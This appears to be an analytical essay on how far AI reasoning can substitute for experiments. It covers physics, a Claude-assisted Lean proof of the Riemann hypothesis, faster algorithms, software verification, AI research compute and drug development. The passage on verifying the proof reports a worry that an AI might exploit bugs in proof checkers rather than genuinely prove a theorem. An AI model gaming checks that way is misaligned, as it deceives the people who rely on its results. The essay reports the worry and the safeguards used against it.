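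AlphaFold has since largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins, without any of the general abilities that Yudkowsky's AI has. This supports his view that computation could solve it. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over five decades, so it shows what reasoning can do with the results of many experiments. Molecular factories did not follow, because a protein's shape is only one of the things their designers would need to know.

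### What a falling apple can't show

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, wrote a long reply to the claim about the apple. A webcam that films two apples side by side shows them falling at the same rate and not moving toward each other. To an observer who knows nothing about the Earth, this looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but with a force of about three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds that would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is smaller, apparently because he forgot to divide by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder.

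More video wouldn't help much, because later frames would repeat what the first 2,000 showed. To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a room in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues more generally that a deduction needs observations that isolate the right variable, and that those rarely turn up by accident.

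He also notes that the apple would fall in the same way inside an accelerating spaceship. Einstein developed general relativity from this idea. A very powerful reasoner might therefore think of relativity after a few frames, as Yudkowsky claims. But the frames would give it no reason to prefer relativity to many simpler theories, and an engineer needs a theory that is true.

The history of relativity supports Yudkowsky's view better than the apple example does. The supplement argues that the wait for the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers first measured the Sun's bending of starlight, did not delay any real progress, since the theory already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending in 1911, and he fixed the error in 1915 by theory alone, before anyone had measured the bending. But he could work without new observations because generations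 of astronomers with good telescopes had already made the ones needed to find the oddity in Mercury's orbit, which amounts to only 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree.

### Known laws that are too hard to compute

An AI that has read the scientific literature doesn't need to rediscover known physics, such as gravity, and current systems apply that physics well. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers from Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers by AI models that had been marked wrong on physics tests. Only 12 contained real physics errors. Most of the rest were marked wrong because of faulty questions, reference answers or grading.

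Knowing the laws of physics is often not enough to predict how something will behave, because the calculations can be impossibly large. In principle, quantum mechanics determines how almost any drug or material behaves. But storing an exact solution by brute force takes one number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, an electron has 1,000 possible positions. The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, therefore have 10⁸⁴ possible arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

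Chemists and physicists therefore use approximations to simulate molecules and materials. The computing time for a common family of methods grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times larger takes about 1,000 times as long. For a more accurate method, the time grows with the fourth power, so the same increase in size takes 10,000 times as long. These simulations save many experiments by picking out a few promising materials from thousands. People still have to make and test these few, because the errors are often as large as the differences that matter. AI may well find better approximations, but nobody knows how accurate a fast one can be for the molecules that matter in medicine and industry.

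Chaos also limits how far ahead reasoning can predict, because small errors in measuring a chaotic system's starting point grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei gives the example of three bodies that attract one another. Even a very powerful AI, he writes, could predict their motion only slightly further ahead than people can today.

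AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape* suggests that brains may also be chaotic. Engineers design computers so that microscopic noise cannot flip a bit, but neurons have no such protection, so tiny fluctuations could change what a brain does next. That would make it impossible to predict a particular brain for long. Chaos matters less for most technology. For example, an aircraft designer needs to know the average force on a wing and can ignore the path of each eddy.

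### Neptune, the positron and superconductors

Astronomers had known since the 1820s that Uranus strayed from its expected orbit. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position on the first night he looked. In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury and proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's prediction because Newton's theory is slightly wrong. The two arguments were equally good on paper, so astronomers had to use telescopes to find out which one was right.

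The positron is a clearer success for theory. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron had extra solutions, which he first took to describe protons. Other theorists objected, and in 1931 he proposed a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson photographed its track in 1932, in a study of cosmic rays unrelated to Dirac's prediction.

With high-temperature superconductors, experiment came before theory. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, found a ceramic that began to lose its electrical resistance at around 30 kelvin, when the record was 23. Within about a year another group had reached 93 kelvin with a related material. Many theorists had thought that little above 30 was possible, and they argued about the explanation for decades afterwards. For 60 years physicists had known the equation that governs the electrons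 in these materials, but they could not solve it for so many strongly interacting particles.

Theory has come before experiment when a short equation described a few objects and people could solve it. Most open problems in medicine and materials are more like superconductivity, which experimenters found before anyone could explain it. The famous successes also make theory look more powerful than it is, because few people remember failed predictions such as Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit that turned out not to exist.

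Whether AI can come up with a new theory at all is a separate question. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can generalise from many examples and prove theorems, but lack any mechanism for leaping from very little data to new axioms, which is how he describes the discovery of general relativity. Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, that several groups have tried to test this by training models only on old texts. Michael Hla trained one on writing from before 1900 and described to it experiments that later led to quantum theory and relativity. It mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon.

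This is weak evidence about the best current systems, because little text survives from before 1900 and models trained only on that text have far less to learn from. Such models can also appear more capable than they are. One that was supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930 sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, probably because some of its texts were misdated.

Zhang's report also describes an experiment that bears more directly on learning from data. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems. It learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. More data of the same kind might not have fixed this, because the model was apparently not fitting one simple law to all the systems.

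### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that could limit an AI however intelligent it is:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data, as in particle physics, where accelerators produce too little to choose between theories
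- intrinsic complexity, including chaos
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics.

He expects these limits to restrict progress severely at first, then less as AI finds ways around them, for instance by testing on cells instead of live animals. He guesses that powerful AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up.

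The guess relies mainly on Amodei's estimate that more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, which occur about once a year. He thinks there would be ten times as many if there were far more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have been made years earlier. His example of such a delay is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that became a gene-editing tool about 25 years after scientists first noticed it.

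However, part of the 25-year delay was spent building sequencing machines and collecting data, which an AI in 1987 would have had to wait for too. In the 1980s scientists had seen only some odd repeats in bacterial DNA. They could recognise the repeats as part of a defence against viruses only around 2005, when databases held enough genomes for them to match the DNA between the repeats to that of known viruses.

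The tenfold figure also depends on the rest of biology speeding up as much. If the major discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times faster while the other half keeps its old pace, biology advances 5.5 times as fast under a weighted sum and 1.8 times as fast under the harmonic mean. Amodei assumes that the rest "mostly follows from them". That is plausible for laboratory methods, which spread quickly, but less so for treatments that need long trials.

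He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both mean a speed-up of at least 100 times. The two views are consistent if research involves a fixed delay. Some experiments must follow one another, and each round takes a certain time, so running more projects in parallel doesn't remove the wait. After the wait, the parallel projects could together produce almost any amount of progress, just as Gustafson's bigger computer does more work in the same time.

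Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because legal and institutional constraints seem more binding to its author than to Amodei. This objection has little to do with how much an AI can discover by reasoning, since an AI that was certain a drug worked would still have to run the trial.

### What reasoning can do about a clinical trial

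Suppose 10% of patients with a disease have a heart attack within two years, and a new drug cuts this to 8%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of patients needed in each group is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two event rates and 7.85 comes from the 80% and the 5%. The answer is about 3,200. In groups of that size the researchers expect 320 heart attacks without the drug and 256 with it, a gap of 64. Chance alone typically moves the gap by about 23 either way, so 64 stands out. With a tenth as many patients the expected gap would be about 6 and the typical effect of chance about 7, and the researchers could learn very little.

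No amount of intelligence changes this arithmetic, because the information isn't in the smaller sample. Reasoning can help only by changing the rates that go into the formula:

| What the researchers change | Event rates | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
| Choose patients at twice the risk | 20% and 16% | 1,400 |
| Find a drug that halves the risk | 10% and 5% | 430 |
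| Measure a common early marker | 50% and 40% | 380 |
| Stop after one year instead of two | 5% and 4% | 6,700 |

The first four rows support the view that good thinking reduces the need for experiments. An early marker, such as a blood test that changes within months, cuts both the number of patients and the wait, even though the drug's proportional effect is still 20%. Amodei similarly attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, and expects more effective drugs to pass faster, as the Covid vaccines did. The last row shows that researchers can shorten a trial by enrolling more patients, but only if the drug starts to work within the year.

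But markers can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate. Checking that a marker predicts what happens to patients takes a long trial, although later trials can then reuse the marker.

Yudkowsky and Soares could object to the 5% rule because it ignores everything researchers knew before the trial. In their supplement, they call the demand for new observations a crutch for people who are prone to hindsight and cheating. If an AI could show that its predictions about drugs usually come true, a smaller trial might reasonably satisfy regulators. Human experts have no such track record, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. An AI would have to build one, and checking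 its first predictions would take as long as the trials do.

### AI cut off from the economy

The same argument arises about the whole economy, because each field tests its ideas in a different place. Some forecasters expect that once AI automates AI research, it will soon become superhuman at everything else, without any experience outside the data centre. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disagrees because he thinks AI gets good at whatever it can practise, and for most work it has only descriptions to learn from. This is like learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. Code is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

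In Reed's view, more efficient learning doesn't help where the relevant data don't exist. Simulations don't help either, because AI researchers couldn't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job was any good. Even in coding, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. He thinks an isolated AI would get better at its tests without getting much better at the work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. He also argues that some facts, such as which product people will prefer, don't exist until people choose.

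Reed's argument is convincing for selling, negotiating and governing, where success depends on how other people respond. It is weaker for chemistry or engineering, where an AI can learn a good deal from known laws and an automated laboratory could supply the rest without help from the wider economy. He may also underestimate how far skills transfer between kinds of work, since people learned quantum mechanics with brains that evolved without any practice at it.

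### What each side would have to show

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes taking one technology at a time, defining it precisely, stating assumptions about the AI (such as the number of AI workers and the machines they control), and estimating how long development would take. For very advanced AI, it suggests starting by assuming a billion systems as good as the best human experts. If those systems could build something in a few years, smarter ones could too.

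People have sometimes judged correctly in advance that a technology was feasible. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could propel a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described satellites that relay signals around the world about 19 years early. Epoch AI, which cites both examples, acknowledges that it picked successes. Both examples also show how much such calculations leave out. Tsiolkovsky was right about the fuel, but he could not have used his equation to predict how many engines would explode before one worked, which determines how long development takes.

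People who expect reasoning to discover a lot would therefore have to show that it reduces the number of attempts needed. They could have an AI predict the results of thousands of experiments before anyone runs them, then count how many could have been skipped without missing anything important. A few drugs or materials that worked as designed on the first attempt would be impressive only if the developers also reported their failures.

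Simulated worlds allow a cheaper test. ARIA, a British research funding agency, puts AI agents in worlds with hidden rules that they have to discover (ARIA 2026). If the designers charged for each experiment and then raised the price, they could estimate σ from how far the agents replaced experiments with reasoning. Such worlds are much simpler than a cell, so the estimate would probably be too high for biology.

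Those who expect hard limits would need to identify a chain of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before, and explain why no marker, model or parallel test could replace any of them; showing that experiments take time is not enough. Amodei's estimate is specific enough to check in this way, since he assumes that a drug will need a few attempts of about a year each. Others can dispute it by identifying which attempts would take longer or which ones an AI could skip.

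## How far has AI sped up fields that need no laboratory?

Mathematicians and most programmers don't need physical experiments, and AI researchers run their experiments on computers. If research is held back mainly by slow physical experiments, AI should speed up these fields first. Events in 2026 tested this prediction on individual tasks within each field. One of the year's largest advances had almost no economic value outside its own field.

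### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number. For one trillion, the estimate is 38,263 higher than the true count of 37,607,912,018. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one trillion can't exceed about 1.1 million, and for larger numbers this limit grows only slightly faster than the number's square root.

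On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, which gives similar limits for primes of a particular kind, such as those that end in 7.

Claude had produced a partial result in August. Anthropic described it as an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the hypothesis itself, and two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, went through the work. In October Alpöge set out to adapt a method that Sergei Stepanov had invented for a similar problem about polynomials. Stepanov's method relies on a function that equals zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude instead repeatedly applied a construction called a theta lift. Claude suggested about √X repetitions for primes up to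 size X. Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude did much of the technical work in areas where he says he has little expertise. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

Most AI results in mathematics have needed far less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

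Experts did not expect the Riemann proof so soon. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao said on a podcast that AI still couldn't touch the problem, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050, as Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. The proof came five weeks later. Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that people extract only part of what they could from the information they already have, at least in a field where the literature contains everything a reasoner needs.

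Famous successes are a biased sample, because companies announce what worked and rarely disclose how many attempts failed. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) therefore gives more weight to the First Proof project. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online. Four AI systems, using models available in late May 2026, attempted them, and experts refereed the answers. At least one system produced an essentially correct solution to seven of the ten, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Any one system might have solved fewer, but the models have improved since May.

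### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published no conventional paper. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had answered four questions:

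1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a subtly different one? Two independent tools compared them and found them identical.
4. Is every step valid? Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof.

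The fourth question became harder to answer in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs, including in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI try this unless asked to. He had nevertheless just written a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's files.

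Checking a proof used to take much longer. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest possible. The referees could not fully certify it, and in 2014 Hales and his colleagues completed a version that a computer could check. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day, because Claude had already written it in Lean.

Proofs written in ordinary language are still hard to check. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which describes work with AI on the theory of Banach spaces, names verification as one of the main bottlenecks, ahead of finding proofs. Tao notes that a website for problems posed by Paul Erdős has dozens of AI-generated submissions, and that no expert has volunteered to vouch for many of them. *Turing Agent* (2026) proposes that AI agents translate such arguments into Lean. AI can also find errors in proofs written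 in ordinary language. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil released a rival attempt at the hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written himself. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

### A proof that nobody can yet explain

The checks establish that the theorem is true but give almost no idea why. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A version in ordinary language runs to about 60,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had put it at more than 250,000 pages but later admitted that this was a joke.

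Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, writing it up clearly, having other mathematicians absorb and accept it, and eventually putting it into textbooks in its most natural form. AI has greatly sped up finding proofs and checking formal ones. Tao considers the last stage the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest to speed up with AI, because it depends on broad agreement among people.

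The time one result takes to pass through a chain of stages like this is the sum of the times of the stages, so Amdahl's law applies and a faster early stage always saves some time. But the number of results that come out each year depends only on the stage with the least capacity. If AI finds and checks 1,000 proofs a year and mathematicians can absorb only 100, the other 900 join the queue. So the slowest-field rule can hold strictly for a field's yearly output even while each result gets through faster.

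Mathematicians can increase the capacity of the slow stages by spending more of their time checking, explaining and absorbing proofs. Tao recommends a shift in this direction, with less credit for being first to a proof and more for exposition and refereeing. But if mathematicians now spend half of their time finding proofs, switching entirely to the slow stages would only double the number they can handle, which is still far fewer than AI could generate. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) adds that formal libraries maintained by AI may make the problem worse, because they grow faster than anyone can read them.

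How much mathematics has advanced therefore depends on the outcome one measures. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the goal is understanding, and that people who lack it can't work out which questions to ask. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and define a proof as something people can share and learn from, a standard that Alpöge's release fails.

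"Empty" seems too strong. Mathematicians have published many theorems that begin "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition, whether or not anyone understands why it holds. The proof is also getting shorter quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 the length of the original. By then Rubinstein, who checked both versions, had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation.

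Neither is a complete proof, though. Rubinstein's guide rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, and Holtz leaves out a key arithmetic bound. Lean has checked the whole theorem, so these gaps don't cast doubt on it, but they show how much people still have to absorb. Two weeks is too short to judge how long that will take, but it would be surprising if AI helped only to find the proof and not to explain it.

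### A large advance in theory with no practical use yet

Theoretical computer scientists study how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. One standard problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Another problem, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and many researchers came to assume that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3. They used this assumption to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too.

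In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the central algorithm. The two researchers then worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, derived further consequences and made it readable. Claude verified the main results in Lean, and the researchers take responsibility for the paper.

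Claude's new algorithm multiplies two matrices, or tables of numbers, when only a small fraction of the entries in the result are needed. Fast multiplication methods normally compute every entry, and computing each needed entry separately repeats a lot of work. The algorithm modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which breaks a multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones. It skips each branch that contributes only to unneeded entries.

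Both authors had already tried something similar, starting from a different and more famous method, and failed. The right starting point had been in the literature for 44 years. People supplied the steps from this algorithm to 3SUM and APSP. Over many years they had shown how to convert one problem into another, mostly to argue that if the first was hard, the second must be too. Used in reverse, the same conversions turn a faster algorithm for the second problem into a faster one for the first. A single discovery therefore led to faster algorithms for dozens of problems, a much stronger spillover than economists find between industries.

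The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is 1.1% smaller than n², and for a billion numbers it is 1.6% smaller. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new exponent halved the work, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. These figures overstate the gain because they ignore constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", so the old methods are still faster on any real computer. The two researchers expect that the exponents can be improved, and they left out slightly better algorithms they had found with Claude because those were much more complicated.

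Theorists nevertheless had good reason to be astonished, because their field studies which problems are hard, and part of its foundation turned out to be false. For now, the same advance has almost no weight in the economy-wide average.

The Riemann hypothesis is a similar case. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, which never errs if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Encryption software needs large primes, but it has long used a randomised version of the test whose chance of error is negligible, so certainty about Miller's test changes nothing for the software's users. Mathematics can take decades to find an application, so these proofs may eventually prove useful, but they are unlikely to affect productivity figures soon.

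### Software: finding flaws and fixing them

Programmers can use the same kind of machine-checked proof to guarantee that a program behaves correctly, but they rarely do because it has taken so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that, in a project with a partner called Theorem, Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it found.

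The seL4 proof shows that the whole system meets its specification. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error, as long as they run one thread at a time and the input stays below a set size. That guarantee is narrower, although attackers often break in through memory errors. Claude's work is therefore not equivalent to 123 seL4 projects, and the comparison also leaves out the people who decided which properties were worth proving. The speed-up in writing such proofs is clearly large, but nobody has measured it on equal tasks.

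Finding flaws has sped up as well, but fixing them hasn't kept pace. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported a count by the security firm VulnCheck, which was critical of the project. The ledger listed 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers and another 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total.

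Some of those reports were probably recent, and a maintainer may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, so the true share could be higher. But a low share is unsurprising. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to confirm that the flaw is real, fix it without breaking the programs that depend on the library, and release a new version. Users then have to install it. AI can write the fix in minutes, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether to accept it.

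If defenders and attackers both find software flaws faster, slow repairs could do more than limit the gain and make security worse until they catch up. A flaw that a defender has found but nobody has fixed leaves users as exposed as before, and attackers with similar tools can find it too. Machine-checked proofs offer a way around this, because a library proven to have no memory errors has none to find or fix.

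### AI research and its computers

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires computing power but not a laboratory. A company can buy more chips, but its supply at any given time is fixed. Suppose its researchers spend 40% of a project writing code, 20% deciding what to try and 40% waiting for results. If AI writes all the code instantly, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.7 times. But if the chips were already busy day and night, the researchers just submit their experiments sooner and wait in a longer queue, and the company runs no more experiments than before. It progresses faster only if its people or its AI choose better experiments or make each one use less computing power. In 2025 a Google DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1%, which directly eases the shortage, but only slightly.

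How serious the shortage is depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer computers. Whitfill and Wu, whose two estimates of σ were 2.6 and −0.1, got opposite answers from the same four companies. A made-up example shows how this can happen:

- Compared with a researcher's pay, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth.
- Companies respond by using 400 times as many calculations per researcher. A tenfold change in relative price has then produced a 400-fold change in relative use, so σ is 2.6, and computing power looks easy to substitute for people.
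- Meanwhile the largest models take 1,000 times as many calculations to train. An experiment on a model of that size now costs 100 times more relative to pay, even though each calculation is cheaper.
- The number of such experiments per researcher has fallen by a factor of only 2.5. Companies hardly cut back when the price rose 100-fold, so σ is 0.2, and experiments look almost indispensable.

The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment must be to be informative. The total number of calculations matters if tests on small models reliably predict results in large ones, but the number of large experiments matters if surprises appear only near full size. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests but never get better at it. An AI that could learn as much from an experiment a tenth the size would have the same effect as ten times as many chips for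 experiments.

Neither specification is clearly better. The raw-calculation estimate uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. Whether improvement in AI could feed on itself depends on σ and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies can run short of computing power for running AI researchers, running their experiments or training the finished model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves for future research how a company would divide its chips among these uses.

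Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). An internal index of its models' capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, though one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

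A programmer who no longer types most of the code may well finish each piece of work sooner, but the index, which measures how good the models are, rose no faster than before. The same gap between faster work and faster progress appears in other sciences. Researchers whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed in 2026 said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, yet more of them saw their backlog of untested hypotheses grow than shrink.

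AI may have helped even though the trend stayed steady, because progress might have slowed without AI if each improvement is harder to find than the last. But DeepMind's computing power presumably grew too, and that could also explain the steady trend, so the trend doesn't show that AI helped.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded much more optimistic. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew in the autumn, or if he meant how often the lab releases models rather than how much each one improves. The October report deserves more weight for now because it rests on an index and a count of code changes, though the company chose both measures. If Kavukcuoglu is right,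 the index should soon rise above its old trend, including for models that didn't get an unusual amount of computing power.

### More papers and more progress

Checking has also become a bottleneck for the institutions that handle research. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where most mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post their papers, limited each submitter to two a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap and described a rise in "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions had still reached 42,152 in October. They might have risen further without the limit, which only affects people who would otherwise have posted more than two papers a month.

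Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had warned of this in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They noted that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or declined. They concluded that producing papers was not the bottleneck, and that using AI to produce more would be like adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a tollbooth. It could also slow science down, because reviewers have more to read, errors spread, and researchers may settle for predictions they don't understand.

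Errors are an important part of this argument. In an earlier review, Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers across 17 fields with an error called leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the data a model learns from. This makes the model appear far more accurate than it is. Many of these papers had passed peer review.

The best reply is that each advance takes more research than the last, so the number of papers had to grow to keep progress steady. If so, the extra research was necessary, and AI could provide much more of it. The historical totals can't settle the matter, because both explanations predict rising output and steady progress.

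The results in mathematics and theoretical computer science are better evidence, and they support the reply. People had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years and to beat the standard methods for 3SUM for decades, so these results count as progress by a standard set beforehand. They also came with machine-checked proofs, so checking their correctness was not a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for the thousands of ordinary papers submitted to arXiv every month. Moderators have no equivalent of Lean for checking a claim that one way of training a model works better than another, and a mistaken claim can look just like a correct one until somebody uses the computing power needed to repeat the experiment.

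## How far has AI sped up biology, medicine and materials science?

Testing a claim in biology or chemistry usually requires a physical experiment, and testing a new drug requires years of trials in people. AI has made several tasks in these fields much faster while others remain slow, so the bottlenecks here are the slow tasks within each field. Drug development is the best-documented case, because companies and regulators record when each step starts and how it ends.

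### From target to approval

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that helps to cause the disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target and is safe, stable and easy for the body to absorb. The best one becomes the drug candidate. After tests in animals, it enters three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and phase 3 repeats that test on a larger scale before regulators decide whether to approve the drug.

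| Step | Typical time | Share that succeed | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 2.5–4 years | varies widely | about 13 months at one AI company |
| Animal tests | about 1 year | about two-thirds | little measured |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 75–90% succeed |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | little or no improvement |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | too few results |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | little measured |

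The times and success rates for the trials and the review come from the American trade group BIO and two data firms, which tracked drugs in development from 2011 to 2020. Multiplying the four success rates gives about 8%, so about one in 13 drugs that enter trials reaches the market.

The 13 months is an average for projects at Insilico Medicine. Researchers at the Hong Kong-listed company report it in *AI Meets IPF*, alongside the industry range of 2.5 to 4 years. The comparison may overstate AI's contribution, because companies decide for themselves when a project has started and projects on well-studied targets have a head start. Still, a saving of one to three years at this step is plausible.

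Clinical development has not become shorter. It took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), citing the health-data company IQVIA. IQVIA (2026) attributes the length to slow patient enrolment, longer trials and gaps between trials. Those gaps grew by three months in the latest data from the IQVIA Institute, the company's research arm. However, a drug that finished a ten-year development in 2025 entered trials around 2015, before most of today's AI existed, so these figures can't show how quickly a drug designed in 2026 will be developed.

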